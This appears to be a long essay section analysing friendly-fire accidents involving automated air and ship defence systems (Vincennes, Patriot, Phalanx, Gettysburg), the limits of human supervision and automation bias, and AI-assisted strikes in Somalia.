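A commander could reasonably reject the ten-to-one weighting. It can be right to act on the less likely possibility. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. After one alarm, firing has a lower expected harm than holding fire if missing an attacker is more than about twice as bad as a wrongful engagement.

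The bombing of the USS Cole killed 17 sailors. Suppose that each missed attacker would also kill 17 people, and that firing on a fishing boat would kill all five people aboard. If every life counts equally, the threshold for firing is 5/22, or 23 per cent, so a single alarm at 33 per cent is enough. For a ship with hundreds of people aboard, the threshold would be lower. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that commanders are obliged to let autonomous weapons take over risky work from their troops whenever feasible, and suggests using them on base perimeters.

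But few missed attackers may succeed, because explosives sometimes fail and ships have other defences. If one missed attacker in five kills 17 people, the average is 3.4 deaths per missed attacker, and the threshold rises to about 60 per cent. Even if every attack would succeed, firing on single alarms would kill 1,000 fishermen a year to save 1,683 sailors. Many people who accept the arithmetic would still oppose firing, because the navy itself would be killing the fishermen.

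The navy often has options besides firing or waiting to be hit. For computer networks, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Larry Lewis, who wrote a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report on military AI, recommends "tactical patience", in which an uncrewed machine moves closer to check whether a threat is real. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* presents this as a way to risk the machine instead of people.

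At the harbour, the navy could send an uncrewed boat to meet the contact. An attack craft doing 40 knots needs about four minutes to cover 5 kilometres, which may be long enough to look at it through a camera. If the contact first appears 500 metres from a crowded ship, the navy has less than half a minute, and the case for firing on weaker evidence is much stronger.

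## Air defence systems that fired on the wrong target

Air defence crews often have only a minute or two to decide whether to fire, so armed forces have for decades automated much of the work of detecting, tracking and classifying targets. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, there is usually an investigation, because the loss of an airliner or a fighter, unlike that of a deer or a skiff, cannot go unnoticed. As a result, air defence has the best-documented record of any kind of highly automated fire. But in several of the best-known cases a person gave the order to fire, and in the deadliest one the crew made the mistake even though the system's data were correct.

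### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system used radar and linked computers to track many aircraft at once and guide the ship's missiles. It also recorded its measurements and many of the buttons its operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty used those recordings to check the crew's memories second by second in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

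The Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the Airbus took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. A few minutes later, one of the ship's guns jammed. To keep the other gun pointed at the boats, the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment around the combat information centre, where the captain was running the battle.

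Aegis picked up the airliner at about 87 kilometres and tracked it correctly, but operators could not tell from the radar how large the aircraft was. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. People had to do that, and an operator first labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" as it headed out over the water.

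The airliner's label changed to F-14 because of a mistake with identification friend or foe (IFF). The supervisor who questioned aircraft by IFF had to choose the area from which his equipment would accept replies and move it by hand to follow the aircraft. He set it over the airliner at Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The equipment probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, with a code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal unusually far. According to the recordings, the airliner sent only its civilian code.

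The crew also got the airliner's altitude wrong. The large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on smaller console displays. The airliner climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it at about 4,100 metres, but in the last minute a petty officer repeatedly called out that it was descending. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which was shrinking. The officer in charge of air defence passed the warning to Captain Will Rogers without checking his own display, which would have shown the aircraft climbing.

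Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and the speedboats took up most of his attention. He had planned to fire at 37 kilometres but waited, because the ship had not detected any radar signals that would identify the aircraft as a fighter. When an officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

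The Vincennes sent nine radio warnings, five of them on a military frequency. The investigation found that the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to listen to the civilian distress frequency. It also found that the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the ship was addressing, and recommended adding the aircraft's transponder code to them.

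The frigate USS Sides, about 33 kilometres away, tracked the same aircraft with less advanced equipment than the Vincennes had. In the same few minutes, its captain correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and gave off no fighter radar signals. One of his crew later said that he and a colleague had recognised a regular airliner and reported it, though the officer they reported to did not recall this. The decision was easier for the Sides because the airliner was flying towards the Vincennes, which the speedboats were also attacking.

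A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist advised the investigators on how stress might have affected the crew. Once the petty officer was convinced he was watching an F-14, he may have unconsciously fitted new information to that belief. The crew's memories were also unreliable. Several people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, or about 2,400 metres, around the time the ship fired. In the recordings, the airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, while falling into the sea. The airliner had not dived before it was hit, but without the recordings, investigators would have had several witnesses saying that it had. Crowe had already told the public that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his account with Fogarty's findings.

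Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the crew's errors had mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the false report of a dive might have been pivotal, and he sent the air defence officer a letter of censure. Crowe doubted that the decision to fire had depended on any one report. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably still have fired. The Secretary of Defense ordered the letter withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation.

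If Crowe was right, a better altitude display might not have saved the airliner. The crew would have needed proof that the aircraft was harmless, which a pilot who isn't listening to the radio cannot easily provide. Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran, for starting the fight with its speedboats and letting an airliner fly into it. His judgement became harder to accept after he acknowledged in 1992 that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters when it fired.

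The crew's recent experience may also have misled them. At least 1,775 airline flights crossed the area in a single week that July, but American ships rarely needed to challenge an airliner. Of the 150 aircraft they had challenged by radio in the month before the shooting, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A crew that had begun challenging an aircraft would therefore expect it to be military.

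### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, made the kind of error that Aegis had not. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify what the radar tracks and show the results to the crew as icons on a screen. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews were mainly defending against ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

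On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from Iraq, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and firing complied with their rules of engagement.

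The target profile was far too broad. It covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, but the board thought it should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met the profile when it began its descent towards its base. One criterion was the lack of an IFF reply, so the computer counted a missing reply as evidence that a target was hostile.

The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had probably lost power. Ground crew had found the encrypted mode working before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. There is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF challenge during the mission. The crew could not follow the procedures for returning without IFF unless they knew it had failed. The missile battery also lacked the codes for a simpler,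 unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture. According to an analysis by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, the Tornado was flying with another aircraft whose IFF was working. The crew would have been more likely to overrule the computer if they had known this.

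The Patriot crew might also have avoided the mistake by waiting. The board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it did not focus on recognising false alarms. The board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them in its published summary, but it found that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the shot. The commander who reviewed the board's work recommended checking every aircraft's IFF by a challenge and reply after take-off, and modifying the Tornado to warn its crew of any IFF failure.

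On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report on how people work with the system, states that the computer had classified the fighter as a ballistic missile. Later accounts describe a false missile track, possibly caused by interference between neighbouring Patriot radars. In these accounts, the crew only switched the launchers from standby to ready, and the system, which was set to fire automatically, then launched by itself.

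If that is correct, the Patriot acted as an autonomous weapon when it shot down the F/A-18, but not when it shot down the Tornado. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew decided to fire because of what the computer showed them. The Army later decided to stop using the fully automatic mode, which is consistent with this account of the F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board cautioned that the data were often insufficient to show exactly what had failed, but it identified two shortfalls besides Patriot's largely automatic procedures. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems also shared information poorly, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

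The board also reviewed an incident in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the aircraft was an F-16 and that the battery had targeted it first. The automated system's behaviour helped cause the pilot's mistake.

Hawley found that a series of tests had already shown Patriot's software misclassifying tracks, but developers had not fully corrected the problem and crews' training did not cover it. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, described the losses as a mixture of human and machine failures, and both explanations support that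 description.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already controlled the decision to fire. They lacked time and information, and without these a second button or a new rule would probably have made little difference. The Vincennes case even seems to support the opposite advice, because its crew might have spared the airliner if they had believed their computer's data. However, following the computer's data would still have led the Patriot crew to shoot down the Tornado.

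### The Phalanx ship gun

Phalanx resembles the harbour gun more closely than Aegis or Patriot does. It is a rapid-firing 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, and navies use it as a last defence against missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. In automatic mode it searches, tracks, assesses whether a contact is a threat, fires and checks the result without human involvement. It does not use IFF and selects targets mainly by their movement, such as how fast they are approaching and whether they would hit or pass near the ship.

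On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards a group of ships that included the American battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective strips meant to draw a missile's radar away from the ship. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, which was 3 to 5 kilometres away, but nobody died.

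The crew chose the automatic mode, and the machine made every later decision. The Missouri was hit because it was behind the chaff, not because the machine classified it as a threat. Either better recognition of chaff or a rule against firing when a friendly ship was in the line of fire would have prevented the damage. The same rule would protect a fishing boat behind a real attack craft.

An earlier accident shows a different weakness in the automatic sequence, at the final step of assessing the result. In October 1989 the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit its intended target, a drone, during an exercise off the US East Coast. As the drone fell towards the sea, the gun treated it as a continuing threat and fired again. Rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.

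In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri was practising with its Phalanx gun in the Pacific, west of Hawaii, while an American A-6 attack aircraft towed the target on a long cable. The gun shot down the A-6 instead of the target, and both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early, while the A-6 was still within the gun's engagement area.

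The officer decided when to allow fire, and the gun selected which of two objects to shoot at. Both were moving through the same part of the sky, and nothing in the target profile distinguished an aircraft with two people aboard from the target behind it. A more patient officer would have prevented the accident without any change to the software, but only by using information that the gun lacked.

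Investigators need to know which mode a weapon was in, but even that may not be enough to tell whether it was free to fire. When the Vincennes shot down the airliner, one of its two Phalanx guns was broken and the other was in an automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on. An investigator who saw only the word "automatic" could easily have concluded that the second gun was free to fire.

### USS Gettysburg

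Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's two crew members ejected before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which covers the Navy investigation published in December 2025.

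The Gettysburg's crew had good reason to expect missiles. The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen a few hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. The Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the whole group of ships, but it had operated with them on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the attack.

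Many of the cruiser's crew did not know when the American jets would return or by what route. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the watch in the combat information centre was also changing over as the aircraft came back. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the ship fired. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems.

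The Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed intermittently throughout the deployment, sometimes displaying old information or failing to match replies with the right tracks. The watch crew did not know it was not working that night because nobody had reported the faults properly up the chain of command. The data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions had also dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. These faults deprived the crew of two separate ways to recognise the jets.

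These faults did not make the shooting inevitable. People on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Navy's code word for possible friendly fire is "Bittersweet", but Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that by the time commanders saw the danger, it was too late for the call to prevent the disaster. An effective order to stop might still have protected the second jet, whose crew saw the first missile explode before the cruiser fired the second.

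The investigation found the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". It also found that he had a poor understanding of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shooting. The published version omits the names of those responsible and any punishments. Navy officials said that the IFF fault also affected other ships, and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems since the incident.

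The investigators treated the Gettysburg's captain more harshly than Fogarty had treated Rogers, partly because they applied a different test. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used, while the Gettysburg investigators measured the captain's decision against "the totality of information available" to him. Rogers' decision would look much worse by that standard, since his ship's computers held the correct altitude and the civilian IFF code. The Gettysburg's captain might have had a better defence under Fogarty's test, because much of his information was wrong or missing.

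The stricter test gives a navy more reason to fix its displays and train its crews before an accident. It can also be unfair to a captain who has a few minutes to decide and cannot examine everything his ship has recorded. To prevent the next accident, it is more useful to ask whether the correct information was on board than whether the captain deserved blame.

### Accidents that were not recognition errors by a machine

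On 12 October 2007, a computerised anti-aircraft gun swung round during an exercise at Lohatla, an army training ground in South Africa, and fired along a line of neighbouring guns, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. The military's inquiry blamed a mechanical fault involving a small broken metal pin, although people often cite the accident as an example of a robot turning on its own side. Better recognition software would not have saved the soldiers, because the gun had not misidentified them as aircraft, but physical stops that kept the barrels from turning towards people might have.

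The US Air Force's loss of three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026 is a weak example for another reason. Press accounts of a preliminary inquiry blamed a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, though commentators cited the loss as a warning about AI. If those accounts are right, the case has more in common with the Russian gunners at the Dogger Bank than with Phalanx, because a person decided to fire. The pilot may have relied on instruments to identify the aircraft, but the decision would still have been the pilot's.

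### Why the cases give no accident rate

The table starts with the cases in which the decision to fire was most automated and ends with a case in which nobody meant to fire on the victims.

| Case | Who or what decided to fire | Main causes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Missouri, 1991 | Phalanx, in automatic mode | Gun treated chaff as a target, with a friendly ship behind it | Four rounds hit the ship, no deaths |
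| US F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot, according to later accounts | Computer classed the jet as a ballistic missile | Pilot killed |
| US A-6, 1996 | An officer allowed fire, and Phalanx chose the target | Order given too early | Both crew survived |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Patriot crew, relying on the computer | Broad target profile, failed IFF, isolated battery | Two killed |
| US Super Hornets, 2024 | Ship's captain | Faulty IFF and data link, poor preparation, unheeded ceasefire calls | One jet destroyed, one narrowly missed |
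| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Ship's captain, relying on his crew | Crew misread correct data | 290 killed |
| US F-15Es, 2026 | Fighter pilot, according to press accounts | Not established | Three jets lost |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Nobody | Broken part | Nine killed |

Human decisions account for most of the deaths, but that does not show that automatic fire is safer. Most of the total comes from the Airbus, which carried far more people than any of the military aircraft. The weapons also have different uses. Crews use Phalanx at short range against a few fast objects, whereas the missiles on the Vincennes could reach aircraft many kilometres away, over some of the busiest airline routes in the region.

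Patriot's accident rate in the invasion of Iraq depends heavily on what is counted. Hawley reports that American Patriot units made 11 engagements, of which two, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two errors would have made up about 2 per cent of engagements. Measured against coalition flights, the rate was one loss in about 20,000. The Defense Science Board put the number of occasions on which a Patriot unit could have observed a friendly aircraft in the millions, which gives a rate of about one in a million or less.

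None of these figures is the false alarm rate. Calculating that would require the number of friendly aircraft the computers assessed and the number they classed as hostile, including those at which nobody fired. When a crew rejects a false alarm, there is no wreckage and usually no inquiry. Many of the observations were also repeated looks at the same aircraft, so they were not independent tests.

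Figures are missing for how many hours crews have left Phalanx in automatic mode and how many harmless contacts it ignored in that time. Dozens of accidents over a few hundred hours might indicate a dangerous gun, but the same number over millions of hours might indicate a fairly reliable one. Exercises also differ from war because crews may deliberately fly aircraft and targets close to the gun.

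Even a reliable figure for air defence would not apply to the harbour, because most airliners carry transponders and follow published routes, and fishing boats often do not. The navy would need to count harmless passes in the harbour itself and how many of them the gun's software classed as hostile, which it could do with the gun unloaded. Aegis was already recording much of the necessary data in 1988, but Fogarty's team studied recordings from a day when something had gone wrong. Recordings from days when a crew tracked hundreds of airliners and fired at none would be just as important for calculating a rate.

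## What human supervisors and operating limits can prevent

In most of the air defence accidents, a person at the controls could have stopped the shot but did not. Armed forces still usually respond to worries about autonomous weapons by promising that a person will supervise them. At the harbour, that person might be a sailor in a control room who watches the gun's display and can press a stop button before the gun fires.

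The sailor will prevent an accident only if five things are true at once:

1. The sailor notices that the gun is about to fire on the wrong contact.
2. The sailor has information that the gun lacks.
3. There is time to act on it.
4. The sailor has the authority to stop the gun.
5. The sailor is willing to overrule it.

If each condition holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the sailor will stop only 59 per cent of the gun's mistakes. But the failures overlap. A tired sailor, for example, both notices less and decides more slowly. The true figure would therefore probably be somewhat higher, though it could not exceed 90 per cent.

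### Watching a machine that is usually right

In 2004, after Patriot's friendly-fire losses in Iraq, the general in charge of the US Army's air defence school asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, recalls receiving the question at the Army Research Laboratory. He answered that people are very poor at watching a machine for hours while nothing happens, and he considers it unrealistic to expect them to stay alert.

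Supervising an automated system also makes people worse at taking over from it. Hawley writes that operators who no longer do the work themselves are slower to notice a problem and take longer to understand the situation. Over months, they may lose the skill to do the work. Simulators are of limited help because it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which a person is most needed.

Making the gun more accurate makes this problem worse. With two sensors whose errors are independent, the harbour gun would wrongly fire on about two fishing boats a year. If six sailors share the watch, each will see a false alarm about once every three years. In the meantime, they will see dozens of alarms caused by real attackers and reasonably conclude that the gun is nearly always right.

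Automation bias takes two forms. People miss a problem because an automated system did not alert them to it, or they follow the system's advice even though other evidence contradicts it. In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. The gauges were always correct. Some students also had an automated aid that announced important events and recommended actions. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students were more likely to miss it than those who had only the gauges. Many also followed wrong recommendations that the gauges contradicted.

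Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, later tested members of the public in several countries on a task closer to air defence. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after seeing advice from a person or from AI. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. People who knew a little about it tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A brief introduction to the harbour gun might therefore make a sailor trust it more than no introduction would.

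Neither experiment involved trained crews or real weapons. Professionals might do better, although the Patriot crews did not. Hawley says unwarranted trust in the system was a major cause of the losses of 2003, and he blames the Army for that trust more than the crews. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot seemed to perform well, the Army shortened training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. Training consisted largely of drills that rewarded the correct sequence of actions, so crews got little practice at questioning what they saw.

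The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and teaches crews to question how the system classifies a track. But Hawley reports that the courses did not become much longer and soldiers still moved to other jobs before mastering this one. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules require of the operator.

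### Information, time and authority

A sailor supervising the gun has little basis for overruling it if the only information available is the gun's own display. For example, if the tracking software has mistakenly attached a suspect boat's history to a fishing boat, the display will show that the fishing boat ignored three warnings. The sailor needs an independent source of information, such as a separate camera, the harbour master's list of departures or a radio call to the fishing fleet.

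The sailor also needs time to use it, and has very little when an attack craft first appears close to the ship. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about the war in Ukraine, describes how safeguards can exist in name only once there are more targets than any operator can review. In that situation, an operator who must approve each shot may offer little more protection than one who can only veto it.

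Time pressure can come from superiors as well as from the enemy. In *AI weapons systems are already here*, Kenneth Roth, a former director of Human Rights Watch, quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who spent 20 seconds on each target picked by an AI system called Lavender in Gaza, and who felt he had "zero added-value as a human". The Israeli military has said that its analysts must examine each target independently. People approved these attacks while relying on a machine's output, so this was not fire by an autonomous weapon. The demand for more targets set the pace, and nothing in the officer's account suggests that the targets would have escaped if he had taken ten minutes.

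After Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that no Patriot fired again during the invasion. The restriction prevented accidents, but it also weakened the defence against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission to fire. Hawley considers it lucky that no more came.

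A safeguard can also fail because the people using it don't know or have forgotten how it works. Before that second accident, commanders had put Patriot's launchers on standby so that someone would check again before anything fired. According to Hawley, the officer who ordered them back to ready only wanted to prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, so his order allowed them to fire. He had the authority to stop the engagement but did not understand the system well enough to use it. An Army board recommended a reprimand, which Hawley thought unfair.

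Hawley does not want armies to give up automation. He accepts that a crew facing a mass of ballistic missiles would be overwhelmed if it had to approve every shot. He also accepts that crews can trust a machine too little as well as too much. He wants operators to assume that the system will sometimes be wrong, and to practise on difficult cases so that they learn when.

### How much harm before someone stops it

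A supervisor who misses a weapon's first mistake may still prevent the next one. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, builds his account of risk on this in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He defines a weapon's damage potential as the damage it could do after it starts behaving wrongly and before a person can correct it. This depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long the correction takes.

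A simplified version counts only wrongful engagements:

D = r × s × t

Here r is the number of engagements per hour, s is the share of them that are wrong, and t is the number of hours until someone notices the problem and stops the weapon.

Suppose a faulty software update makes the harbour gun treat fishing boats as attack craft just as the fleet is coming home. The gun fires on six boats an hour, 90% of them fishing boats. If the sailor on watch needs half an hour to realise what is happening and shut the gun down, D is 6 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 2.7 fishing boats. If nobody is watching and the next shift discovers the problem after eight hours, D is about 43. If the gun had ammunition for only 20 engagements, D would fall to 18.

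If four guns around the harbour have received the same update and each fires at the same rate, they will hit nearly 11 fishing boats in the first half-hour. Scharre considers this an important difference between machines and people. One person's mistake can kill many, but identical weapons may all make the same mistake at once, which thousands of people are very unlikely to do. He is mostly right, though people can share errors too. The Russian gunners at the Dogger Bank were all expecting torpedo boats, and several ships fired on trawlers together.

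Scharre compares two weapons that home on radar signals to show why flight time matters. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and a pilot has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that explodes on its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each can destroy only one target, but if both mistook a civilian radar for a military one, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to come across it. A reusable drone with several missiles could make the same mistake repeatedly.

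Trained people can take a long time to correct a fault even when they are watching closely. Scharre gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a repair tag hid the light that would have shown that a cooling valve was closed. Operators found the closed valve after eight minutes, but they took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open, because its indicator had failed.

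Scharre recognises that risk depends on the chance of a fault occurring as well as its damage potential. The simplified formula works best for faults that somebody will notice. A gun that hits two fishing boats in half an hour is obviously malfunctioning, but if it hit two a year, people might blame bad luck, and t could be years.

### Do people make fewer mistakes?

Supervision makes sense only if people can recognise at least some of the mistakes that machines make, but people also misidentify targets. In a 2018 report, CNA (formerly the Center for Naval Analyses) attributed about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. A sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter, and a helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children because the crew expected an attack.

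CNA argues that a person's approval of the final shot is a weak safeguard, and that safeguards throughout the targeting process protect civilians better. From 2009, NATO-led forces in Afghanistan did more to protect civilians in advance. For instance, they used surveillance to learn what normal civilian activity looked like in an area, so that soldiers had less to work out under pressure. CNA reports that civilian casualties fell with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness.

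The war changed in other ways during those years, so the new procedures may not explain all of the improvement. But the approach makes sense for the harbour. An officer who has studied weeks of recordings will know that the fleet races home before a storm. The officer can then change the gun's settings when a storm is forecast, which is much easier than recognising one fishing boat at night within seconds. The final check is still useful because nobody will foresee everything.

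CNA also warns against judging a weapon by whether it follows the rules. It cites an early study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary cars because they did not anticipate other people's bad driving, though they were never at fault. The study is a poor guide to current self-driving cars, but a harbour gun could fail in the same way, obeying every instruction and still killing fishermen who had misread a chart.

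Some soldiers who have made such mistakes themselves also support keeping a person in charge. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

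Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by pointing out contradictions between his sources, but he objects to letting it decide in close ground combat. A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers can judge behaviour and context, while software only compares patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean or high altitudes.

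His own experience supports this view poorly, since human judgement failed even though he had good information and elite troops. A machine would at least not have been tired after 20 hours. Identifying targets in the air is also harder than he suggests, as the Patriot and Gettysburg incidents showed. His argument is stronger where a soldier can do something that a gun cannot, such as shout a question, wait, or remember that children play on that road every afternoon, and weaker where the soldier has only the same blurred image as the machine and must decide at once.

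Nobody seems to have published a comparison of people and an autonomous weapon judging the same real contacts with the same information. CNA's figure of one half leaves out the farmers whom soldiers correctly left alone, so it is not an error rate. It shows that people make many deadly mistakes, but it does not show that a machine would make fewer.

### AI-assisted strikes in Somalia

Project Maven, a US military programme, assists personnel with AI software that searches drone video for people and vehicles. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis published by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, reports that the US military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017 and finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm there.

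The figures in the table are second-hand. They come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's version of the article. The deaths per strike are calculated from these figures.

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
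| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from the higher toll per strike.

Maven may have contributed to both. One of its aims was to find more targets faster, which can lead to more civilian deaths even if the software recognises every object correctly. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to Bot Mutiny, this loosened a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. More junior commanders could also approve strikes. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen,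 Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a separate investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, which links the civilian toll to such rules.

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it. These figures therefore cannot show whether Maven caused the deaths or prevented others, since even more people might have died under the looser rules without it. Palantir, which makes Maven's main software platform, says the technology is critical to protecting civilians, but these figures don't support that claim.

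Official casualty counts are an unreliable check. After a strike near El Buur in April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. The Intercept (2019) reported that the command admitted a year later that the dead included a woman and a child. The Pulitzer Center (2023) reported that a Pentagon inquiry acknowledged both deaths but found that the people involved had followed standard procedures. It is not known whether Maven played any part in the strike.

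During the October 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the US military rejected his claim. If Barakat was telling the truth, the commander misidentified the people in a vehicle that the software had correctly detected.

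People decided to fire in all these strikes, so none of them is evidence about autonomous weapons. They do suggest that a person's approval may not protect civilians when the machine supplies more targets and the rules require less certainty.

### Limits on what, where and when a gun may fire

Unlike a supervisor, operating limits rule out some mistakes in advance. States have proposed several such limits in international talks. How useful they are at the harbour depends on how fishermen and attackers behave.

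A gun that is allowed to attack only objects, never people on foot, will not fire on a farmer it misidentifies as an infiltrator or a deer it misidentifies as a person. This limit does little for fishermen, because the gun can still attack their boats. Restricting it to targets that never carry people, such as missiles, would protect fishermen much better if the software could always tell missiles from other objects, but Patriot's computer misidentified the British Tornado, which had two people aboard, as a missile.

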